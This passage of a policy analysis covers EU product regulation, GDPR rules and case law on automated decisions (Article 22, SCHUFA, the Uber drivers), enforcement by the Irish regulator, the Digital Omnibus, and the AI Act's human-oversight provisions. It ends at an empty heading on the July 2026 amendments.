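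When the regulation took effect in May 2021, only 20 assessors were authorised under it. By October 2022, there were 36, and they had received about 8,100 applications from manufacturers and issued just under 2,000 certificates. An application usually took 13 to 18 months. Nearly 23,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire, most by May 2024, and the assessors expected to have issued about 7,000 new ones by then.

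At the rate that estimate implies, roughly 260 certificates a month, the remaining 16,000 or so would have taken about five more years. This calculation is crude, because manufacturers were dropping some products and could combine others in one certificate, but the system was clearly not going to meet the deadline. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others, provided the manufacturer had applied in time. By the end of 2024 there were about 50 assessors.

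The availability of devices also suffered. In a 2022 survey by the trade body MedTech Europe, more than half of the companies said they planned to cut their product range. Manufacturers have an interest in making the rules look harmful, and firms drop old products for many reasons, but heart specialists also warned that they might lose catheters used to keep newborns with certain heart defects alive until surgery. These catheters sell in such small numbers that the cost of a new certificate can outweigh the profit.

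It is unclear whether the devices became safer. The EU's medical device database might help to answer this, but only parts of it became compulsory, in May 2026. The extension kept products on sale under the old certificates, so for years many patients received devices that nobody had yet examined under the stricter rules. A stricter outcome rule, or stricter checks on it, protects people only once there are enough qualified assessors to apply it. Lawmakers who plan outside assessment for a new kind of product should find out how many qualified assessors there are before they set a start date.

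The shortage also weakened competition between assessors, because a manufacturer that could once look for a lenient one among 80 had to take whoever had time when only 20 were left. This removed one pressure towards leniency, but it also let slow or expensive assessors keep their customers. The European Commission's *2025 Annual Progress Report on Simplification, Implementation and Enforcement* (2025) announced a revision of the rules to help innovation, and the Commission proposed one that December. Among other changes, the proposal would end the fixed five-year limit on certificates, which would spare assessors much repeat work.

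### What the system achieves

The strongest argument for uniform product rules is that without them, a press maker, like the robot maker in the earlier comparison, might have to build several versions of its machine. Even if one version satisfied every state, the company might still have to pay for 27 sets of tests.

EU countries sell each other goods worth about four trillion euros a year. In PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Questions and answers on the Single Market Strategy*, the Commission says the single market raises the EU's GDP by at least 3 to 4 per cent. That figure also covers services, capital and workers, and it depends on a guess about what Europe would look like without the single market. Ashton cites a 2025 survey in which 62 per cent of firms called the EU market for their main product fragmented, but few businesses want to return to national approvals. Finland, the Netherlands, Portugal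 and Sweden's *Non-paper of FI, NL, PT, SE on the upcoming European Product Act* (2026) calls the product framework a cornerstone of the single market and supports strengthening it.

The safety record is harder to judge. Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous non-food products, carried 4,671 alerts in 2025, 13 per cent more than in 2024 and more than double the 2022 figure. Cosmetics accounted for 36 per cent, toys for 16 and electrical equipment for 11. The total is a poor measure of how well the technique works, because alerts rise when inspectors find more dangerous products as well as when more are on the market, and because cosmetics do not carry the CE mark.

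According to Ashton, 2,006 of the alerts concerned products from China, many of which reach consumers through online marketplaces. In a targeted check of toys and small electronic devices from four large marketplaces in 2025, authorities found that 55 per cent broke the rules, and 84 per cent of the products they tested in laboratories were dangerous. The authorities chose goods they already suspected, so the rates for ordinary purchases should be lower. In most such cases the seller had presumably ignored the requirements, so a better standard or a stricter assessor would not have helped. But about a third of the alerts (1,648) concerned products from within the European Economic Area.

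Inspectors check very few of the products people buy. In 2024 national authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants, or about 46,000 across the EU. An April 2026 evaluation by the EESC concluded that the problems lay in enforcement, not in the rules. Boledi (2026), writing for Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, likewise blames how the rules interact and how authorities enforce them. Industry has an obvious reason to prefer enforcement against its foreign competitors over new duties for itself, but the inspection figures support the argument.

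### The revision of 2026

The Commission planned to revise the framework in 2026 through three initiatives that it called the European Product Act. They cover standard-setting, the New Legislative Framework itself, and market surveillance (the inspection of products already on sale).

The Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation on 6 October. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), it would set clearer deadlines for standards the Commission requests and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. The Commission expects the changes to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Manufacturers could use interim texts while a committee finishes the full standard, and other standards organisations could help with urgent or specialised work. The proposal would also write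 free access into law and require standards bodies to let small firms, civil society and researchers participate effectively.

Some of these aims conflict, because a committee with more kinds of members usually takes longer to agree. Orgalim wants to save time by shortening votes and dropping translation periods, which would make it harder for a small Portuguese firm to follow the drafts. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, would replace the present system with a permanent independent body inside the Commission that could also assess standards against fundamental rights. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal and lists the uncertain legal status of harmonised standards among the reasons for it. Parliament and the Council now have to agree on a text.

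The plans for market surveillance are a bigger break with the past, since they would move some power from national authorities to the EU. In September, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) described a draft law that included liability for online marketplaces, centralised enforcement and a fee to pay for inspections. France has called for an EU surveillance authority. Orgalim and BusinessEurope also support one, as long as it does not take over the work of national inspectors, who know their own markets better.

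The fee may matter most. Customs officers checked 203 of every million imports for compliance with product rules in 2022 but only 82 in 2024, because the number of parcels grew so quickly. If a fee on each parcel helped fund inspections, the inspection budget would grow with the number of parcels.

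## Data protection: one text with national variations

The EU had good reasons to choose either a minimum floor or a uniform rule for personal data. Data protection shields people from more powerful organisations, as labour law does, which favours a floor. It also lets data cross borders, as product law does for presses, which favours a uniform rule, because a company with one European customer database would struggle to follow 27 laws. The EU first tried a directive, then replaced it with the GDPR, a regulation that lets states vary some points. Both laws contain a rule about decisions that software makes alone, which is probably the EU's oldest rule on the human oversight of AI.

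### A directive that left little room

The 1995 Data Protection Directive was based on the treaty's internal market article. It listed the grounds on which an organisation could use personal data, such as consent, a contract, or a "legitimate interest" that outweighed the interests of the person concerned. Spain added a condition to the legitimate interest ground. Without consent, a firm could rely on it only if the data came from public sources such as telephone directories. Two trade associations, one for consumer lenders and one for direct marketers, challenged the rule.

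In 2011 the Court of Justice ruled against a Spanish rule that let firms process personal data without consent on the basis of their legitimate interests only if the data came from public sources (ASNEF, C-468/10). The Court described the harmonisation under the 1995 Data Protection Directive as "generally complete" and its list of grounds for processing as exhaustive, so no state could add a condition to any of them, even to protect people better. Spain could tell firms to treat the use of non-public data as a more serious intrusion when they weighed the interests, but it could not decide the result in advance for a whole category of data.

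In practice the law still differed a good deal between countries, because each state wrote its own statute and chose its own penalties. The British regulator, for example, could fine a company at most 500,000 pounds. In 2012 the Commission estimated that these differences cost businesses about 2.3 billion euros a year, a figure that depended on its assumptions about paperwork.

### Where the GDPR lets states differ

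The GDPR has applied directly in every EU member state since May 2018. Governments could not agree on everything, so they included several dozen opening clauses, which let states add or vary rules on specific points.

| Subject | What states may decide | What some of them did |
|---|---|---|
| Children's consent to online services | The age from which a child can consent alone, between 13 and 16 | In their first laws under the GDPR, Portugal and Sweden chose 13, Italy and Spain 14, France 15, and Germany and Ireland 16 |
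| Data protection officers | Which further organisations must appoint one | Germany required one in firms where at least 20 people regularly process personal data by computer |
| Fines on public bodies | Whether regulators may impose them, and how large they may be | Austria exempted public authorities, and Ireland capped most such fines at 1 million euros |
| Employment | "More specific" rules on workers' data | Finland let employers use only data directly necessary for the job, even if the worker consents to more |
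| Automated decisions | Which decisions software may make alone, with safeguards | Germany let insurers settle claims by software alone where the software grants the claim |

The clause on children sets a default age of 16. A state may lower it as far as 13 but not raise it, so a parliament cannot use the clause to give 17-year-olds stricter protection.

The clause on fines matters for AI in government. In 2021 the Dutch data protection regulator fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for its use of applicants' nationality, including in software that flagged childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. Under the same regulation, an Austrian regulator could have ordered a ministry to stop but could not have fined it.

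The GDPR does not cover policing, which falls under a separate 2016 directive. The directive prohibits decisions that harm a person and are made solely by software, unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. These rules are a minimum, and the directive expressly lets states adopt higher safeguards. A state may therefore restrict crime-prediction software more tightly than the EU does, but it has much less freedom over a bank's credit model.

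### Employment rules under Article 88

Article 88 lets states adopt "more specific" rules on workers' data, by law or through collective agreements. The rules must include suitable measures to protect workers' dignity and rights, particularly where employers monitor them.

During the pandemic, schools in the German state of Hesse streamed lessons by video. The education ministry asked pupils or their parents for consent but not teachers, because Hesse's data protection law already let employers use staff data where the employment relationship required it. The teachers' staff council went to court. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled (C-34/21) that a national rule counts as "more specific" under Article 88 of the GDPR only if it adds something particular to employment and contains the protective measures that the article requires. Courts must disregard a rule that merely repeats the GDPR's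 general conditions, unless it meets the GDPR's separate requirements for a legal basis in national law. The judgment also cast doubt on the federal German law on employment data, which used very similar wording.

The second case concerned a German company that had tested the personnel software Workday by transferring staff data to its American parent's servers. An agreement with the works council allowed the transfer of certain data. One employee complained that the company had also sent his salary, private address and other details. The company argued that courts should leave it to management and the works council to judge what was necessary. In December 2024 the Court rejected this argument (C-65/23), holding that a collective agreement under Article 88 must also respect the GDPR's general principles and legal grounds for processing, and that judges may review it in full. Germany's Federal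 Labour Court later awarded the employee 200 euros.

A state or a union can add protection under Article 88 but cannot use it to excuse an employer from the GDPR. If Portugal required a recruiter to look at every application that ranking software rejects, the rule should be valid, since it is specific to hiring and protects applicants. Portugal could not declare that ranking software always complies with the GDPR. Article 88 is therefore close to a minimum floor, although a state has to add something tailored to employment and cannot simply tighten the general rules.

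### What Article 22 says

Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. A refused loan or a rejected job application would normally count, but a film recommendation would not. The idea comes from a French law of 1978, and the 1995 directive contained an earlier version of the right.

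There are three exceptions. Software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least provide human intervention and let the person state her point of view and contest the decision. Tighter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

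European regulators have read the contract exception narrowly. Their joint guidelines of 2018 say that an automated decision isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would do. The regulators accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to draw up a shortlist, but an employer with forty applicants would struggle to make that case.

Article 22 of the GDPR is a procedural rule. It governs who makes a decision and what the affected person can do afterwards. It sets no limit on mistakes, so a fully automated lender that wrongly refuses one applicant in ten can comply with it. Other articles require accurate data and fair treatment.

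The second exception is an opening clause, which states have used in different ways. Since 2018, France has let public authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone, provided that they can explain to the person how the algorithm worked. Its Constitutional Council added that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. This rules out some machine learning, though probably not a model that an authority trains once, tests and then leaves unchanged. Germany's exception for insurers mainly covers claims that the software grants, much like California's law on health insurance.

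### Two cases about credit scores

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with groups of people with similar characteristics. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA which data it had used and how. It gave her the score and a general outline but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also said that the bank alone had made the decision.

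In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA (C-634/21), holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. The Court read "decision" broadly to close a gap. The bank typically cannot explain a score it didn't calculate, and SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation under the rules on automated decisions if it had made no decision. The Court also settled an old dispute by reading Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation breaches it even if the person never objects.

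SCHUFA therefore needed an exception. It had no loan contract with the applicant, so it had to rely on her explicit consent or a national law. Germany had a provision on credit scoring, but the court that referred the case doubted its validity. The Court of Justice left that question to the German judges. It warned, much as it had in ASNEF, that a state may not use the opening clause to authorise scoring that breaks the GDPR's general principles, or fix in advance the balance between the interests of lenders and borrowers.

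The next case concerned what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk in an automated assessment. In February 2025 the Court ruled (C-203/22) that she was entitled to learn the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a technical account of every step would satisfy this requirement. The Court suggested that the company could tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

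Dun & Bradstreet had pleaded trade secrecy, and an Austrian law generally excluded access where it would reveal a business secret. The Court rejected this general exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs secrecy against access in each case. The uniform text again overrode a national variation, this time in favour of the person rather than the firm.

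The ruling gives borrowers information they can use. For example, a woman who learns that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill can check whether the bill is hers. Regulators have begun to fine lenders that fail to explain rejections properly. In 2025 Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company 492,000 euros for not properly explaining, when applicants asked, why its software had rejected their credit card applications despite their good credit.

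### When a human signature counts

Article 22 does not apply when a person genuinely makes the decision. A bank that lets software refuse loans must offer applicants human intervention and a right to contest the refusal. If a loan officer considers each case first, the bank owes the applicant neither under this article, even if the officer nearly always agrees with the software. Firms therefore have an incentive to add just enough human involvement to avoid the article, and the experiments on reviewers suggest that this may catch few mistakes.

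The 2018 guidelines say that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be more than a token gesture, so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

Courts have applied similar tests, with the following results:

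| Case | Who was supposed to decide | What the court concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers dismissed for alleged fraud, Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2023 | A risk team in Kraków | Uber had not shown that the team's part was much more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied |
| SCHUFA, Court of Justice, 2023 | The bank | The score is a decision if the bank draws strongly on it |
| Austrian employment service, Supreme Administrative Court, 2023 | Counsellors, who saw software's estimate of each jobseeker's chances | A lower court had to examine how far the estimate determined the counsellors' decisions |

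The Uber case resembles that of the courier with the locked account. A lower court had accepted that Uber's employees investigated the fraud reports. The appeal court asked what those employees were qualified to do and what they had examined, and it noted that nobody had heard the drivers. Uber had to prove that people were involved, which seems right, because a dismissed driver cannot see what happens in an office in Kraków. The 825 million euro fine of 2026 extends the same idea. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) ties the fine to Article 22 and describes an automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement".

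None of these tests measures whether the reviewer improves decisions. A trained, authorised officer who reads the whole file but defers to the score in every doubtful case would probably satisfy the guidelines. A court could still find under SCHUFA that she drew strongly on the score. But the lender can answer that income and existing debts also mattered, which applicants would find hard to disprove. The platform work directive avoids part of the problem because its rights to reasons and review also cover decisions that software only supports.

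### One regulator for a company's whole European business

A company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with one data protection authority, the one in the country of its main establishment. This lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which consists of the national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor. The Board has one month, or two for complex matters, to decide by a two-thirds majority. After that, it decides by a simple majority. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's.

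Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company faces one investigation instead of 27. The Dutch regulator therefore handles a Lisbon courier's complaint about Uber, although she can also sue the company in a Portuguese court.

In 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead regulator, so any national authority could act against it. The Italian authority made it take ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month, within half a year of the launch. In early 2024 OpenAI's Irish company took over responsibility for European users. The Italian authority finished its case with a fine of 15 million euros, which OpenAI appealed, and sent the file to the Irish authority.

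### The dispute over Ireland

Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland. So do most American and Chinese AI companies, according to *AI*, an October 2026 statement by noyb, the Austrian campaign group of the lawyer Max Schrems. The Irish Data Protection Commission is therefore the lead regulator for much of the software that Europeans use.

Its critics say that it is slow and lenient. In June 2013 Schrems complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States, and the final decision came in May 2023, after the case had gone to the Court of Justice twice. The Board's binding decisions offer unusually direct evidence of leniency, because they show both what Ireland proposed and what it finally imposed. In the WhatsApp case of 2021 Ireland proposed a fine of between 30 and 50 million euros, the Board told it to reconsider, and the fine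 came to 225 million. In the Facebook transfer case Ireland proposed ordering the company to stop the transfers but not fining it. The Board required a fine, and Ireland imposed one of 1.2 billion euros, then the largest under the GDPR.

The Irish regulator also challenged in court the Board's order to open a wider investigation into Meta. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in January 2025.

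Ireland argues that its record is better than its reputation. In 2022 its regulator accounted for about two thirds of all data protection fines in Europe by value. Helen Dixon, who led the regulator until 2024, argued that it has to hear every party and write decisions that survive an appeal, and that speed alone is a poor test. Its budget also grew from under 2 million euros in 2014 to about 28 million a decade later, which suggests that the government did not want a weak regulator. Still, companies appeal most of the large fines, and by early 2025 the state had collected less than 1 per cent of the amount fined.

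Ireland does not appear to be a special case. By November 2023, according to a Commission report on the GDPR, national authorities had imposed more than 6,680 fines worth about 4.2 billion euros, including 2.8 billion euros in Ireland. They had registered nearly 2,400 cross-border cases, in which lead regulators had issued about 1,500 draft decisions and 990 final decisions that found an infringement. Separately, noyb found that only 1.3 per cent of the cases before national authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The share was lower in the Netherlands than in Ireland, although the Dutch authority has since issued some of the largest penalties. Many cases are trivial or end in a settlement, so a low share doesn't prove neglect.

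In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on procedure in cross-border cases, which applies from April 2027. An investigation should normally take no more than 15 months, plus up to 12 more for complex cases, or 12 months under a simplified procedure. Authorities must share their main findings earlier, and the same rules will apply across the EU on which complaints they must accept and when they must hear the parties. Such deadlines might have shortened the wait for Uber's suspended drivers, but they speed up lenient decisions as much as strict ones.

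### Whether competition moved into enforcement

The studies of labour standards and pollution suggest that competition weakens enforcement more readily than it weakens written law. The lead-regulator system raises the reward for weak enforcement, because one country's lenient treatment of a company also applies to the company's users in all the other countries.

The evidence that competition for investment weakened enforcement is mixed. The Board's corrections show that Ireland repeatedly wanted to punish large companies less than most other authorities did, but they don't show why. Google and Facebook chose Dublin years before the GDPR, mainly, it seems, for Ireland's corporate tax rate, language and skilled workers. A small authority facing highly paid lawyers might have been cautious even if it wasn't trying to protect investment. The Netherlands, which also hosts foreign technology companies,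 has fined Uber at least four times. If competition drove enforcement, companies should move their headquarters after severe decisions, but there is no clear pattern of that.

The uniform text made differences in enforcement matter more than before, and the EU needed a second mechanism, the Board, to limit them. The Board normally acts on a draft decision, so it can multiply a fine but can do little when a regulator never submits a draft. The new deadlines may help more in those cases. Lawmakers who plan a uniform rule on AI should expect the same difficulty wherever one country's regulator acts for all.

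### The attempt to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal would have replaced Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that organisations may make such decisions where one of the three exceptions applies. The contract exception would have applied "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The three safeguards would have stayed.

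The first change keeps the same exceptions but would encourage courts to read them more generously, because the text would start from permission. After SCHUFA, a court starts from a prohibition and reads the exceptions narrowly. The second change would have let a bank replace its loan officers with software and call this necessary, even though the officers could have made the same decisions.

The Council resisted the changes to the structure of Article 22. Its first redraft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (Council of the EU, 2026), came in February and appeared to drop them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In April the Council of the EU's *Explanatory Note* (2026) said that the next version preserved "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". That version still kept part of the second change in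 a recital, an explanatory paragraph that courts use to interpret a law. In the May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (Council of the EU, 2026), the recital states that the fact that a human could make a decision does not stop an organisation from leaving it to software. Where several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should use the least intrusive.

So the compromise would have kept the prohibition and widened one exception. For a mortgage applicant, this might differ little from the Commission's text, since lenders would rely on the contract exception under either.

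Other parts of the May draft would reduce national variation. Each national authority now publishes its own list of the uses of data for which an organisation must first assess the risks, and a single EU list would replace these lists. National authorities would also have to keep their guidance consistent with the Board's. Under the April version, they were to issue no guidance on matters that the Board had covered.

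The package also affects the right of access, which people use to find out that software judged them. Under the Commission's proposal, an organisation could have refused a request made for purposes other than protecting the person's data. Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports a European Trade Union Institute study that found the proposal weakens workers' data rights, and notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. The proposal's wording might well have let a company refuse a driver who wanted evidence for a dismissal case. The Council's May draft is narrower because the organisation would have to demonstrate an abusive intention. However, its examples include an intention to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", which an employer facing a lawsuit would probably cite to refuse a request.

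The Council was due to agree its position in June, but Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* by AAVIT, a technology trade association. The Council reached agreement on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The most disputed part would let companies train AI on personal data without consent on the ground of a legitimate interest, though people would keep a right to object. In April the Council's presidency had wanted to delete a similar article because regulators already accepted this ground and the article would add nothing. According to noyb, the October version adds an automatic presumption that the company's interest prevails. If that reading is right, the article would settle the balance of interests in advance in favour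 of AI companies throughout the EU, which ASNEF forbade Spain to do in favour of its citizens.

The European Parliament has not yet taken a position, and negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until it does, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl reported that Parliament was expected to be ready in February 2027. Parliament's talks paused in early December over a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original wording.

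### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as national law when it left the EU, and could then change it on its own. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules have applied since February 2026.

| Text | Starting point | Contract exception | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law in force | A prohibition in principle | Only where automation is necessary, which regulators read narrowly | Explicit consent, or a law with safeguards |
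| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Permission on listed conditions | Applies even if a human could decide | The same |
| Council draft, May 2026 | As in the law in force | A recital says that it applies even if a human could decide | The same |
| UK law since February 2026 | Permission, except for decisions based on sensitive data | No longer needed for ordinary data | Almost any lawful ground, including a legitimate interest |

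A British employer may now let software reject job applicants without their consent if the employer has a legitimate interest in doing so. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law therefore relies on applicants to ask for a review after the decision. If software rejects 10,000 applicants and one in a hundred asks for a review, any mistakes in the other 9,900 decisions go uncorrected.

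The British text is firmer than the EU's in one respect, its definition of a solely automated decision. It defines this as a decision with no "meaningful human involvement" and requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result, whereas the EU's test comes from guidelines and case law. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, which could make the test clearer or easier to pass.

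The EU has accepted the change. In December 2025 the Commission renewed until 2031 its decision that British law protects personal data to an essentially equivalent standard, so data still flows freely between the EU and Britain. This may be because the prohibition matters less than the safeguards, or because the Commission did not want to disrupt trade. Five months after the British act became law, the Commission proposed permissive wording of its own. It gave legal certainty as the reason, though competition may also have played a part.

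In Manchester, a platform may let its software lock a courier's account, but must offer her a person to complain to afterwards. In Bratislava, where the platform work directive is already national law, a person must make the decision before the account is locked.

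## How the AI Act combines floors and uniform rules

The AI Act places duties on the companies that develop AI systems (providers) and on the organisations that use them (deployers). For providers, it works much like EU product law, with one set of requirements in all 27 member states. Member states have more freedom to regulate deployers, although lawyers disagree about how much. Most of the Act's oversight rules do not apply yet, and in July 2026 the EU postponed and amended them.

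### The oversight rules on the grid

Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, generally counts as high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment. AI also counts as high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and policing.

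| | States may go further | No state may go further |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule fixes the result** | No general rule | Article 14: people can effectively oversee the system |
| **The rule fixes the steps** | Article 26: deployers assign competent overseers, follow the provider's instructions and keep logs | Article 14(5): two people separately confirm a biometric match |
| **The rule requires the organisation's own analysis** | Article 27: some deployers assess the impact on fundamental rights | Article 9: providers run a risk management system |

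The placing of Articles 26 and 27 is open to dispute, and Article 14(5) has exceptions.

According to *Article 14* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The provider can build in oversight measures, such as a stop button, or specify measures for the deployer to take, such as a second reading of difficult scans. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

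Article 14 requires only that people be able to oversee a system, and it leaves the method open. A CV-ranking tool with a clear override button could satisfy much of the article even if no recruiter ever pressed the button. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but this may achieve little, since recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed discriminatory software despite a warning.

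Article 14(5) adds a procedural rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose the software produces 100 false matches and each officer spots 60 per cent of those she sees. One officer lets 40 through, and two who judge independently let 16 through. If the second officer spots only 30 per cent because she knows the first has confirmed the match, 28 get through. The requirement to confirm matches separately therefore matters a great deal. According to the Act's preamble, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, the system's logs may be enough to record the two checks. Such logs can show that two people confirmed a match, but hardly that they judged it independently.

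The second check also increases the number of correct matches that are rejected. If each officer wrongly rejects one correct match in ten, two officers together reject 19 in 100. That seems acceptable when a false match can lead to an arrest. Yet the Act lets EU or national law waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where mistakes can deprive people of their liberty. States may also restrict identification from recorded footage more tightly than the Act does. One country could therefore require three officers to confirm such a match while another requires only one.

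The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' main duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, support them, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These rules cover some of the conditions for effective review, but they set no minimum time per case and do not require anyone to tell reviewers when they were wrong. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions. If the instructions specify two minutes per application, an employer presumably has to allow two minutes. A provider can therefore write procedural rules for its own customers, though it has a commercial reason to keep them undemanding.

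Article 27 is a management rule. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, it applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. It does not apply to delivery platforms or ordinary private employers. For most of the purposes in Annex III, the organisations it covers must describe, before first using a system, how they will use it, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then notify the authority that supervises AI systems on the market.

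The grid has no general outcome floor, such as a limit on wrongful decisions that states could tighten, but a state could set one for workers. Article 2(11), as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets states keep or introduce rules that protect workers better when employers use AI, and allows collective agreements that are more favourable to them. Portugal could therefore forbid platforms from suspending more than one employed courier in a hundred without good reason.

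### What states may add

In 2021 Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the Commission's draft placed duties mostly on high-risk systems, but its stated scope covered the marketing and use of AI in general. Product laws do not normally harmonise matters on which they impose no requirements. Under the draft, a member state could not have limited the carbon footprint of low-risk AI, even though the EU itself had set no limit. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called this a "cliff edge" between strict rules for some systems and practically none for the rest.

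They were less certain about national rules on how people use AI, because earlier product laws had placed no duties on users and so offered no precedent. They thought that even existing French rules on the transparency of public-sector algorithms might be at risk. The Court of Justice had resolved a similar problem in *Philip Morris* (C-547/14, 2016), where tobacco companies challenged a directive on packaging because it seemed to let states go further than its own rules. The Court upheld the directive by reading it as harmonising only some aspects of packaging and leaving the others to the states. But the tobacco directive expressly covered only "certain aspects", and the draft AI Act had no such wording.

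Under Recital 1 of the final Act, states still may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI unless the Act explicitly authorises them. Two other provisions, Article 2(11) on workers and Recital 9, address part of the criticism. Recital 9 preserves national limits on the use of AI if they fall outside the Act's scope or pursue "legitimate public interest objectives other than those pursued by this Regulation". Examples include labour law and the protection of minors, insofar as the rules are not specific to AI.

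Recital 9 gives states less room for their own rules than it seems to. The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and nearly every national rule on overseeing AI would have the same aims. A state can keep a general rule that only doctors may prescribe medicines, but a rule that a loan officer must review every refusal by software would be harder to defend, because it is specific to AI and protects the same people from the same harm as the Act. A recital also only guides how the articles are read and cannot override them.

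Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, agrees that the duties of providers are uniform but argues that Article 27 sets a floor. No public body has to use AI, so a city that declines to buy a system is acting as a customer. Gill-Pedro compares such decisions to what EU trade law calls selling arrangements. In *Keck* (1993) the Court held that national rules on how shops sell goods do not normally restrict trade if they affect domestic and imported goods alike, unlike rules on what the goods contain. A public body may therefore examine a system in more depth than Article 27 requires, or examine one that the article does not cover. Gill-Pedro gives the example of a local authority worried that a spam filter might discard emails from suicidal residents.

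The argument is convincing for a decision by a single public body, but weaker for a national law. A parliament that orders every bank to carry out deeper assessments is not acting as a customer, and Recital 1 expressly mentions restrictions on use. Gill-Pedro accepts that the conclusion may not hold if public authorities coordinate their decisions in a way that divides the market.

States have a better basis for adding duties on deployers in Article 26(3), which leaves "other deployer obligations under Union or national law" unaffected. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius observed that this clause, in the draft, covered only high-risk systems. If they are right, a state has firmer legal ground for adding duties where the EU already regulates deployers than where it does not.

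Italy has tested how far a member state can add its own rules to the Act. Its Law 132 of 2025, in force since October of that year, reserves medical decisions to doctors, and decisions on law and evidence to judges. It also confines AI in the intellectual professions, such as law, to supporting tasks. In 2024 the Commission asked Italy to avoid overlaps between the draft law and the Act, and questioned the draft's limits on uses that the Act permits. The final law dropped a separate labelling duty for AI-generated content and a closed list of permitted uses in courts, but kept the limit on the professions. One clause states that the law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the Act.

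The Commission's comments are not a judgment, but they suggest that it reads Recital 1 broadly. Until the Court of Justice decides, the answers probably look like this:

| National measure | Would it be lawful? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of CV-ranking tools must add a second warning screen | No | Provider duties are uniform |
| Low-risk chatbots must display their energy use | Probably not | The Act harmonises marketing even where it sets no requirement |
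| A city assesses a system more thoroughly than Article 27 requires, or declines to buy it | Yes | The city is free not to use AI |
| A person must review every job application that software rejects | Probably | Article 2(11), if job applicants count as workers; the GDPR's employment clause also leaves room |
| A loan officer must review every loan that software refuses | Uncertain | Article 26(3) supports the rule, and Recital 1 counts against it |

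### The amendments of July 2026

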